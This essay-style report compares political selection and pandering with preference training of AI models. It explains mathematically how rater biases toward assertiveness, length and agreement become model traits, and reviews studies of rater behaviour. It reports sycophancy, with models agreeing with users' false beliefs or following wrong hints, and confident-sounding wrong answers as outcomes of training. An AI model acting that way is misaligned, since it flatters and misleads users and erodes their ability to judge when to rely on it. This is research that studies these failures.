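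Elections may put able people in office even when voters respond to some useless cues. Several economic models predict the opposite, since able people tend to have better-paid careers to give up. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, tested this prediction against Swedish records. About 90% of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took a cognitive ability test at military enlistment, usually at 18. Psychologists also interviewed those with at least a middling score and rated their potential as leaders.

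Average scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament (MPs). On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average for all men, and MPs 0.84. Mayors had the same average scores as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees on both the cognitive test and the leadership rating. Doctors did better than any of these groups on the cognitive test.

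Privileged families might give their children both high scores and political connections, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings. The gap between politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population on the cognitive test, and 78% as large for leadership. So most of the politicians' advantage seems to be their own rather than their family's. The test scores cover only men, but a measure of earning power that also covers women shows the same pattern, and women in politics stood out at least as much as men.

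This is good evidence that a democracy can have able leaders, but we can learn little from it about voters' judgment. Swedes vote mainly for a party's ranked list of candidates. Since 1998 they have also been able to mark one candidate on the list as their favourite, but only a handful of people have overtaken candidates the party ranked higher this way. The party decides who gets the winnable places, and the largest party in a town's governing coalition picks the mayor.

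Ability may count for more at higher levels partly because party members can watch a politician at work before promoting them. Of the MPs who won seats in 2010, 72% had won a seat on a municipal council for the same party at some point since 1982. Dal Bó and colleagues also point to the candidates' own decisions, saying that able people enter politics out of an interest in policy and that good pay for full-time posts helps to keep them there.

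### Selection by voters in Finland

Finland's municipal elections are a better test of voters. Each person votes for one candidate, and a party's seats go to its candidates with the most votes. The parties almost always list their candidates alphabetically, so the order doesn't show which ones they prefer. Voters choose from a median of 76 candidates.

*Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) linked the results of six municipal elections between 1996 and 2017 to tests that Finnish men take during military service. It also includes scores for a smaller sample of parliamentary candidates. The table gives the average scores on five of the eleven measures. Dutifulness covers honesty and respect for social norms, such as whether someone would return the extra money if a shop gave them too much change.

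| Test | Population | Unelected local candidates | Elected councillors | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 22.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 27.8 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 20.1 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 25.3 |
| Leadership motivation | 14.7 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 23.5 |
| Self-confidence | 22.5 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| Dutifulness | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 14.3 |

The winners scored higher than the losers on all five measures, but much of the difference between councillors and the population arose before anyone voted. On the verbal test, local candidates as a whole averaged about 1.7 points more than the population, and the winners averaged 0.7 points more than the candidates. Around 70% of the winners' advantage over the population therefore came from who stood for election. The same calculation gives about 60% for arithmetic and more than 80% for leadership motivation.

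Parties probably did little of this early selection. Local branches tend to accept most people who want to stand, and the Left Alliance tells prospective candidates that anyone can run. Jokela and colleagues suspect that people's decisions to stand matter more than party screening, but their data cannot separate the two.

Voters' choices added modestly to the ability of those elected. Winners scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than losers on the verbal test and 0.17 higher on the arithmetic test. A randomly chosen winner would have a higher verbal score than a randomly chosen loser only about 54% of the time.

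Voters didn't clearly reward self-confidence itself. Winners were somewhat more self-confident than losers, but self-confident people also tend to score higher on the other tests. Among candidates with the same scores on those tests, an extra standard deviation of self-confidence went with a 1.3 to 2.5 percentage point lower chance of winning, a noticeable difference given that about a quarter of all candidates won. An extra standard deviation of arithmetic ability went with a chance 2.5 to 4.4 points higher, and an extra standard deviation of dutifulness with a chance 2.3 to 2.8 points higher. But the self-confidence score comes from a questionnaire the men filled in at about 18, so it may not reflect how confident they seemed to voters years later. The tests also measured warmth poorly, so it's unclear whether voters rewarded it.

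Voters could pick out abler people from such a long list perhaps partly because many were choosing someone they knew. In a survey about the 2017 election, around half of respondents said they knew their candidate personally, and fewer than 10% had learned about the candidate through the campaign. Voters may also have judged candidates by occupation or education, which are visible and correlate with the test scores.

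In *Personality traits and cognitive ability in political selection*, a research summary from the Stockholm School of Economics, Meriläinen suggests that flashy campaigns may mislead voters less easily than some people think. Finland's local elections are a weak test of that, because the median candidate in 2017 spent less than €200. Voters' personal acquaintance with candidates can't fully explain why abler people tend to win, because the tendency was stronger in larger municipalities, where voters are less likely to know the candidates. Competition is also tougher there, and abler candidates may run better campaigns.

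The abilities the tests measured also seem to matter in office. Jokela and colleagues studied very close contests between candidates of the same party, where chance largely decides who gets the seat. Councils that ended up with more members who scored high on leadership motivation had healthier finances. The estimates for cognitive ability were in the same direction but too uncertain to rely on.

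Voters can reward manner and ability at once. Lenz and Lawson cite a 2010 study that found an advantage for better-looking candidates in both municipal and national elections in Finland.

### Why an official might follow a mistaken public

Candidates can change their policies more easily than their faces, voices or test scores, and an official may adopt a policy because voters already favour it. Economists and political scientists call this pandering when the official has reason to think another policy would be better. It resembles an AI assistant agreeing with a user who is wrong.

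*Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) models an official who chooses between two policies, one of which voters think is more likely to be right. An able official knows which policy is right, while a less able one has only imperfect information. Voters see the choice but not what the official knew, and they may or may not learn how the policy turned out before the next election. They then vote for the official or a challenger, depending on who they think is more likely to be able. The official wants both to choose the right policy and to stay in office.

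To illustrate the incentive with numbers, suppose everyone initially thinks the popular policy has a 60% chance of being right. Half of all officials and half of all challengers are able. Less able officials rely on advice that is correct 75% of the time. An official gains one point for choosing the right policy and one point for being re-elected.

Now suppose that a less able official's advice favours the unpopular policy. Combining the advice with the initial 60%, the official should give the unpopular policy this chance of being right:

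$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.75}{0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.25} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The official therefore has good reason to doubt the popular policy, but must also consider what voters will infer. If all officials act on their best information, able ones will choose the popular policy 60% of the time and less able ones 55% of the time. Voters who see only that an official chose the popular policy should put the chance that the official is able at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.55), or about 52%. If the official chose the unpopular policy, the chance is about 47%. The challenger has a 50% chance of being able, so the official wins only by choosing the popular policy.

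If voters will not learn the result before they vote, an official who follows the advice gets 2/3 of a point on average, all from the policy. Choosing the popular policy gets the official only 1/3 of a point on average from the policy, but also a guaranteed point for re-election, so the official does better by pandering.

Now let $q$ be the chance that voters learn the result in time. When they do, they re-elect an official who was right and remove one who was wrong. When they don't, they judge by the policy's popularity, as before. The official's expected points are

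$$\text{unpopular policy: } \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3}q \qquad\qquad \text{popular policy: } \frac{1}{3} + (1 - q) + \frac{1}{3}q$$

If re-election is worth one point, the official does better by following the advice when $q$, the chance that voters learn the result, is above 50%, and better by pandering when it is below. The more the official values office, the higher $q$ must be for following the advice to be the better choice. If re-election is worth two points, $q$ has to exceed 62.5%.

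Voters who understand these incentives will limit the pandering. If less able officials always chose the popular policy, only able ones would choose the unpopular policy, so choosing it would win votes. In the example, when voters never learn results in time, less able officials end up ignoring unpopular advice only about one time in nine. This depends on voters asking why an official might have made a popular choice. A rater who takes an agreeable answer at face value doesn't limit pandering in this way.

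Canes-Wrone and her co-authors also found that pandering depends on how close the race is. An official who is far ahead of the challenger, or far behind, has little to gain from one popular decision, so they may as well do what they think is right.

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) instead makes voters unsure about officials' motives. The officials all know which policy is right, but some don't share the public's interests. Voters take a popular decision as a sign of good motives. If officials value office highly enough, they all choose the popular policy whatever their motives, so voters cannot tell which officials have good ones.

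Maskin and Tirole conclude that some decisions are better left to people who don't face re-election, such as judges. The case for this is strongest when the public knows little about the issue, learning more would be hard, and the results of decisions are slow to appear. These conclusions are mathematical, so they follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure how often real officials pander.

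### Conditions that favour substance

Knowledge helps people judge ability if it bears on the choice they have to make. Voters in a Finnish town may know a candidate as a colleague or neighbour, whereas an American who follows politics closely can still know nothing useful about two candidates in a primary. This suggests that a rater's expertise in the subject of the question matters more than their general education. For example, a nurse may notice a wrong dose in a confident answer that would fool an economist.

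Raters can check the outcomes of some tasks without being experts. They can see whether a program passes its tests, or use an answer key to mark a sum they couldn't do themselves. Career advice and summaries of long reports are harder to check, so manner can influence their ratings more. But being able to check an outcome makes no difference if nobody does, as with the confident but inaccurate advisers whose record people had to pay to see.

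Timing also matters. A user who presses thumbs-up straight after reading advice is like a voter who judges a policy before it has taken effect. The user may learn a week later that the advice was bad, but by then the rating has counted in its favour. Developers could correct for this by collecting ratings after users have seen the results.

Checking a few answers may not be enough. If training rewards only approval, the assistant is like an official who cares only about re-election. In the numerical example, such an official does better by following the unpopular advice only if the chance that voters learn the result in time is above 75%.

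## How does a bias in raters become a trait of the model?

An election can only choose among the people who stand, and in Finland the candidates already had most of the winners' advantage on ability tests. Preference training has a similar limit. It makes some of a model's possible answers more likely and others less likely, so how common a trait becomes depends on the model's answers before training as well as on the raters. Shapira and colleagues worked out this relationship mathematically for sycophancy.

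### Reweighting the base policy

If preference training struck a perfect balance between raising the reward and staying close to the base policy, the trained model would give each answer with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right]$$

An answer's new probability is its base probability times a weight that grows with its reward, divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 when $\beta = 2$.

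No other policy does better. For any policy $\pi$, the training objective from the first section works out as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty for differing from $\pi^*$, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical.

Here a larger $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure, but many papers multiply the KL penalty by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means less. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a $\beta$ of 0.02, which would be 50 in the notation used here. A value of $\beta$ also means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ in this notation.

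Now let $g$ measure some trait of an answer, for instance 1 if the answer is assertive and 0 if it isn't. Its average in the trained model is the base average of $g \times e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the base average of $g$ gives the central result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\ e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if, among the base model's answers, those with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. Training then makes the trait more common, and it makes the trait less common if those answers tend to have smaller weights. This is true whether the reward was for the trait itself or for something that tends to accompany it.

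Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement with a user's false belief, but their theorem holds for any trait measured on a bounded scale. They don't extend it to assertiveness.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$, where $p$ is the share of base answers with the trait, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the answers have the trait and zero when all or none do, so reweighting can't produce a trait that no base answer has. Likewise, if a base model states a fact the same way whatever the user believes, training has hardly any sycophancy to amplify.

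Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{change in the trait} \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)$$

A yes-or-no trait then spreads if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Under stronger pressure, a trait with the higher average can instead become less common, because the weights grow exponentially with score and a few very high scores can outweigh many middling ones. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user and score 1 each. The other half correct the user, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% score 5. Agreement scores higher on average, 1 against 0.25, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its share rises from 50% to 52%. At $\beta = 1$ the few high-scoring corrections have enough weight to reduce that share to about 25%.

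### When rewarding confidence costs accuracy

Suppose 60% of a model's base answers to a question are correct, 50% are assertive, and tone is unrelated to correctness. With $\beta = 1$, let the reward be half a point for being correct plus one point for being assertive. An answer with both qualities gets a weight of $e^{1.5}$, or 4.48. One that is only assertive gets 2.72, one that is only correct gets 1.65, and one that is neither gets 1. Multiplying these weights by the base shares and rescaling so the results total 100% gives the second column of the table.

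| Share of answers | Base, tone unrelated to correctness | After rewarding both | After rewarding only assertiveness | Base, assertive answers more often wrong | After rewarding only assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and assertive | 30% | 52% | 44% | 20% | 29% |
| Correct and hedged | 30% | 19% | 16% | 40% | 22% |
| Wrong and assertive | 20% | 21% | 29% | 30% | 44% |
| Wrong and hedged | 20% | 8% | 11% | 10% | 5% |
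| All correct | 60% | 71% | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| All assertive | 50% | 73% | 50% → 73% | 50% | 73% |

When raters reward both assertiveness and correctness but give assertiveness twice the weight, the model's accuracy still rises from 60% to 71%. Rewarding charisma more than competence therefore doesn't have to make a model less competent, but the remaining mistakes become harder to spot because the share of wrong answers that sound confident rises from half to nearly three-quarters.

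If raters can't tell which answers are correct, only assertiveness earns a reward. Accuracy then stays at 60%, but confident errors rise from 20% to 29% of all answers.

Accuracy falls only in the last case, where the base model's assertive answers are wrong more often than its hedged ones. Raters who reward only assertiveness there unintentionally select for errors, and accuracy drops to 51%. Adding half a point for correctness would instead raise accuracy slightly, to 63%. If the pattern were reversed, with assertive answers right 80% of the time and hedged ones 40%, rewarding only assertiveness would raise accuracy to 69%.

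A model can sound surest on the questions it is most likely to get right without showing this fortunate pattern, because the covariance compares possible answers to the *same* question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on an easy question and sounds sure 80% of the time, while on a hard question it is right 30% of the time and sounds sure 20% of the time. Suppose also that tone and correctness are unrelated within each question. If a user asks both equally often, assertive answers are right 78% of the time and hedged answers 42%, so the model's tone is useful. Rewarding assertiveness by one point leaves accuracy unchanged on both questions, but the model now sounds sure on the hard one 40% of the time, and its assertive answers are right only 72% of the time.

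### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of base answers that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, one of the $N$ samples has to be $y$ and the other $N-1$ have to score no higher, so selection multiplies its base probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. Leaving ties aside, the same steps as before give

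$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\ U^{N-1}\right)$$

When the best of $N$ answers is chosen, a trait spreads if it is common among the highest-scoring answers, and a larger $N$ gives more weight to the very top. If raters reward only assertiveness, half the base answers are assertive, and ties are broken at random, then the best of two is assertive 75% of the time and the best of four 94% of the time. If 40% of answers are wrong whatever their tone, choosing the best of four raises the share of answers that are both assertive and wrong from 20% to 37.5%.

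The selected answers can still look close to the base policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an upper bound of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ on the KL divergence between them. For the best of four, this bound is 0.64. If half of the base policy's answers were hedged, removing all of them would produce a divergence of 0.69, which is only slightly higher. A limit on overall drift therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will stay the same.

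Best-of-$N$ and the exponential formula are similar but not equivalent. Best-of-$N$ uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which sample it picks, while the exponential weights depend on the size of the gaps between scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a compromise that picks a sample at random, giving higher-scoring samples better odds. As the number of samples grows, its results approach those of the exponential formula, which is not generally true of ordinary best-of-$N$.

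### From raters' choices to the reward

In preference training, the reward comes from raters' comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into scores. If raters prefer the assertive answer 60% of the time, or by odds of 1.5 to 1, its score is about 0.4 higher than the other answer's.

Shapira and colleagues use what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic to test whether raters' choices produce a reward for a trait. It covers only pairs in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it, and it is the average over those pairs of the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the answer with the trait. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the statistic equals the difference in average score between answers with and without the trait. That difference determines whether the trait spreads under weak pressure.

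A modest bias in raters can become a large one in the model. If every assertive answer beats every hedged one by the same gap, training multiplies the model's odds of giving an assertive answer by the raters' odds of preferring one, raised to the power $\beta$. For example, if a model starts out assertive half the time and raters prefer assertive answers 60% of the time, the trained model is assertive 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$, matching the raters, and 88% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

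Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through an even smaller bias. They suppose that a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely as a result to choose a particular kind of answer, such as an emotionally validating one. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the overall preference moves only from 50% to 53%, a score gap of 0.12. At $\beta = 10$, that would raise the favoured kind of answer from half of the model's output to 77%. The strained raters are hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that many raters share.

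More ratings won't remove such a bias, just as pooling judgments didn't remove people's shared impressions of a face. If raters who work together make similar choices, their employer may not be able to measure the bias well either. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers.

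Knowing how often raters choose answers with a trait isn't quite enough to predict what training will do. Suppose that nine in ten assertive answers beat hedged ones 60% of the time, while the tenth is obviously absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the assertive answer in 54% of comparisons, but the absurd answers lose so heavily that they lower the average score of assertive answers below that of hedged ones. Very weak training pressure would therefore make assertive answers less common. With a little more pressure, the absurd answers almost disappear, the mild preference for the other assertive answers outweighs their effect, and by $\beta = 1$ the share of assertive answers has risen to 57%.

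Real reward models don't fit raters' choices exactly. Sometimes no set of scores could, for instance when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model still learns a bias that is large enough compared with the model's errors. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, it is certain to learn any bias above 0.125 on the log-odds scale. A 60% preference is about 0.4 on that scale, well above the threshold.

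### Testing the covariance

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had language models write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. When the researchers applied best-of-$N$ to a different model's answers, sycophancy rose with $N$ on those prompts and fell on the rest.

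This supports the mechanism but also shows its limits, since the correction received the higher reward on most prompts. Part of the measured gap may also come from tone rather than agreement. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, and they point out that the agreeing ones may have sounded more encouraging or assertive, which reward models might score higher whether or not a response agrees with the user.

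The theorem describes an ideal optimum, but real training consists of many small updates and may stop well short of it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that a similar law holds for each update. The change in a trait equals its covariance with the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. This is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. It doesn't require training to reach an optimum, but it can't be used to forecast the change because the ratios are known only after the update.

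In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint supposedly from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different training runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then tested whether swapping one wrong hint for another changed the model's answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while those trained with less reliable hints, or none, did not.

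No rater was involved, and nothing in the reward favoured agreement. The small model was presumably more likely to be right when it followed the hint than when it relied on its own arithmetic, so agreement and correctness went together during training, and the model kept following hints when they were wrong. Sycophancy in a model therefore does not prove that its raters favoured agreement. A model could also learn to sound confident without raters favouring confidence, if correct answers in its training data happen to sound surer than wrong ones.

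A model can also replace one trait with another when the first is penalized. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

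That last result suggests that a trained model's behaviour can't be inferred directly from its reward model. The reward model in this experiment was one of the five that *One Bias After Another* found to favour direct wrong answers over hedged ones, yet training with it didn't make the model more confident until the researchers penalised length. Perhaps the model rarely hedged in the first place, so there was little hedging to train away.

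### Five predictions

Taken together, the research on elections and the covariance theorem suggest five things to look for in models trained on people's preferences:

1. They become more assertive.
2. Their answers become longer and more polished.
3. They become warmer and agree with users more.
4. These changes are largest where raters can't check the answer.
5. Accuracy rises where raters can check it.

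Experiments with confident candidates and advisers make a fairly strong case that training on human preferences rewards assertiveness. An LSE article on US House elections also reports that voters feel more negative about candidates whose policy positions are ambiguous, though a vague position is not the same as an honest doubt. Training is therefore more likely to discourage vague hedges than probabilities and ranges. In real races for governor, apparent confidence made no visible difference, perhaps because every candidate looked fairly sure. Models that seldom hedge before training may likewise have little room to become more assertive.

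Length has no counterpart in the electoral research, so the prediction about length rests on a guess that raters take a long answer as a sign of effort or knowledge. The prediction about polish has somewhat more support, if a polished answer is the written equivalent of a competent-looking face. Developers may have already weakened the preference for length. *One Bias After Another* found that an older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised wordy answers, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

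The evidence on warmth conflicts. Candidates with likable faces had no advantage in Senate races. But *The relative weight of character traits in political candidate evaluations*, by Laustsen and Bor, found that warmth mattered more to voters than competence, leadership or integrity, both in American election surveys from 1984 to 2008 and in an experiment with English partisans. The surveys alone would prove little, since people may call a candidate warm because they already support them, but the experiment found the same thing. Warmth is therefore more likely to sway voters than the studies of faces suggest.

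The evidence on agreement is weaker because it comes mainly from mathematical models of pandering rather than from experiments. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. If they are right, training on users' ratings should produce more sycophancy than training on ratings by independent annotators. They haven't tested this.

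The prediction that gains in manner are larger on questions raters can't check has the best electoral support, from Lenz and Lawson's work on television viewers and from the experiments with photographs on ballots. The theorem alone doesn't imply it. In the worked example, assertiveness rises to 73% whether or not raters can recognise a correct answer, because it earns one point either way. The prediction holds only if raters who can check an answer give less weight to how it sounds, as informed voters seem to do with looks. The arithmetic does imply that when raters can't check, more of the added confidence is in wrong answers, with confident errors at 29% rather than 21%.

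The Finnish evidence modestly supports the accuracy prediction, since the candidates voters chose were only slightly more able than those they rejected. Raters who can run a program or consult an answer key should choose much better than the voters did. But training on their choices can only make the model favor answers it already gives. At $\beta = 1$, a half-point reward for correctness raises accuracy from 60% to 71%, but on a question the model gets right only 1% of the time, the same reward raises accuracy to just 1.6%.

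## Which traits do people reward when they rate AI answers?

The five predictions about trained models assume that raters respond to manner much as voters do. Raters do respond to manner, but the effect varies by trait. They seem to dislike expressed doubt more than they like expressed certainty, and they tend to score longer answers higher. Whether they favour agreement with the user depends on who is rating and what the user has claimed.

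### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues measured how much each kind of error lowered an answer's score before they varied the tone of answers. Crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error appeared in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and details that misrepresented the request or source text lowered it much less.

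Raters may give factual errors little weight because they don't mind them or don't notice them. The experiment on tone suggests they often don't notice. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which crowdworkers marked a factual error, and the share in which the researchers found one when they checked a sample more carefully.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
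|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, the reverse of the true order. They were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned a flat 60 pence for each pair of answers, so they got nothing extra for time spent searching.

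The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only 300 answers spread over five instructions, or about 60 answers per figure. The gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is a difference of two or three answers. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is much larger.

Raters' general impression of an answer probably affects how they judge its specific qualities. As an attention check, crowdworkers sometimes saw a model's answer to a different question. They rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, although being off topic doesn't make an answer false. An assured tone may create a good impression that affects other judgments in the same way. The rating task also matters, since crowdworkers' overall scores depended more on an answer's errors when they had to look for errors first.

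Across all the answers, overall scores correlated with assertiveness ratings at 0.68. Raters may like an assertive tone, but good answers may also tend to sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show how much the tone itself affected the scores.

### Penalties for doubt

The cautious answers in that experiment got the lowest overall scores, while the authoritative ones scored only slightly higher than the ordinary ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* found a similar asymmetry in existing preference data, including collections from OpenAI and Anthropic. Phrases that signal doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases that declare certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters slightly preferred plain statements to both.

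A public reward model trained on this data ranked the three kinds of wording in a similar order, but with much larger differences. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose a certain opening over a doubtful one about 94% of the time, a far stronger preference than the data show. But the model was trained on complete answers, so its scores for fragments may be unreliable.

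Another experiment helps explain why plain statements do so well. The researchers showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, again with only the opening of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was plain. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People take a plain statement as confident, so an assistant gains little by adding "I'm certain".

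Training on such preferences should therefore make models more assertive mainly by removing expressions of doubt, a change that a researcher who counted only words like "definitely" would miss. The analysis pooled all expressions of doubt, so it can't show whether raters judge a stated probability more favorably than other expressions of doubt, as people did when advisers gave one.

Removing expressions of doubt also takes away information people can use to decide when to rely on an AI. In a longer version of the capital-city game, the AI sounded certain when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time. Even in the rounds where its wording matched its accuracy, they made the right decision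 only 86% of the time.

Rewarding an assured tone does more harm when models sound assured without good grounds. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and score its own uncertainty. They then trained another model on human ratings to measure how assertive the explanations were. The correlation between assertiveness and GPT-4's certainty was only 0.3.

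When 467 Americans rated how assertive such explanations sounded, their ratings had a correlation of about 0.15 with the model's certainty. That figure understates the link, because the researchers had rewritten some of the explanations to sound more or less assertive. Among the explanations they hadn't rewritten, the correlation was still only about 0.2, so a rater who goes by tone learns little about how sure the model was.

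### Length, lists and refusals

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 of conversations between people from many countries and 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

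The researchers compared answers within each conversation, so the person and the prompt stayed the same. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer, where it appeared on the screen and its other measured features. They estimated how many rating points went with one standard deviation more of each feature:

| Feature of the answer | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
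| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

These differences are modest compared with the 52 points that separated the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Relevance and coherence also raised ratings. Both are closer to substance than length is, but the researchers could measure them only crudely. For example, they measured relevance by using a small language model to estimate how similar an answer's meaning was to the prompt's.

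The researchers designed the caution-phrase measure to capture safety, including warnings and caveats, so its result is compatible with the penalty for doubt. Raters seem to accept a warning as long as they get an answer, but they dislike refusals, as Hosking and colleagues also found.

Before their conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Being "factual and informative" averaged 88.7 out of 100, just behind being helpful and relevant at 89.6. Length was not among these qualities, but participants tended to find longer answers more factual and informative. Length predicted this impression better than any other measured feature, though the link was weak. The density of numbers and names, a crude sign of factual content, barely predicted it.

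This looks rather like voters who say they want competence and then judge it from a face. But the survey put "factual" and "informative" in the same question, and longer answers often are more informative, so participants may have been right about informativeness.

All these figures are associations, because nobody lengthened an answer and measured how its score changed. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and one model suggests a single method while another suggests three. The longer answer may score higher because its second method suits the user's carpet. The researchers had no independent check of whether answers were correct or useful, so they can't say how much of the 5.56 points came from length itself and how much from the extra content.

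Later in each conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model, and the association with length fell to 1.84 points. The first estimate accounted for some models being better on average, but not for a model being especially good at a particular kind of question. If such a model also wrote more on those questions, part of the first association would have come from the model's skill rather than the length of its answers. Later turns differ in other ways too, so this may not explain the whole drop.

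Some people want longer answers. A search of participants' written comments found that 24% had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. If length is a matter of taste, rewarding it isn't an error, although a model trained on everyone's ratings will give long answers to people who want short ones.

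The typical answer in PRISM had only 57 words, so participants were often choosing between a sentence or two and a short paragraph. Their ratings don't show that people would prefer a two-page answer to a one-page answer. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers only up to the point where they became repetitive.

### Agreement, right or wrong

In Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's preference data, the 23 features correctly predicted raters' choices in about 71% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data did about as well. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. But the analysis didn't separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong, so it can't show whether raters reward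 flattery.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* separated the two by having a language model grade both how valid the user's claim was and how much each answer supported it. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more supportive answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less supportive one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own prompts. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built with annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

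The three collections differ much more when users are wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. The gap for these invalid claims was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points.

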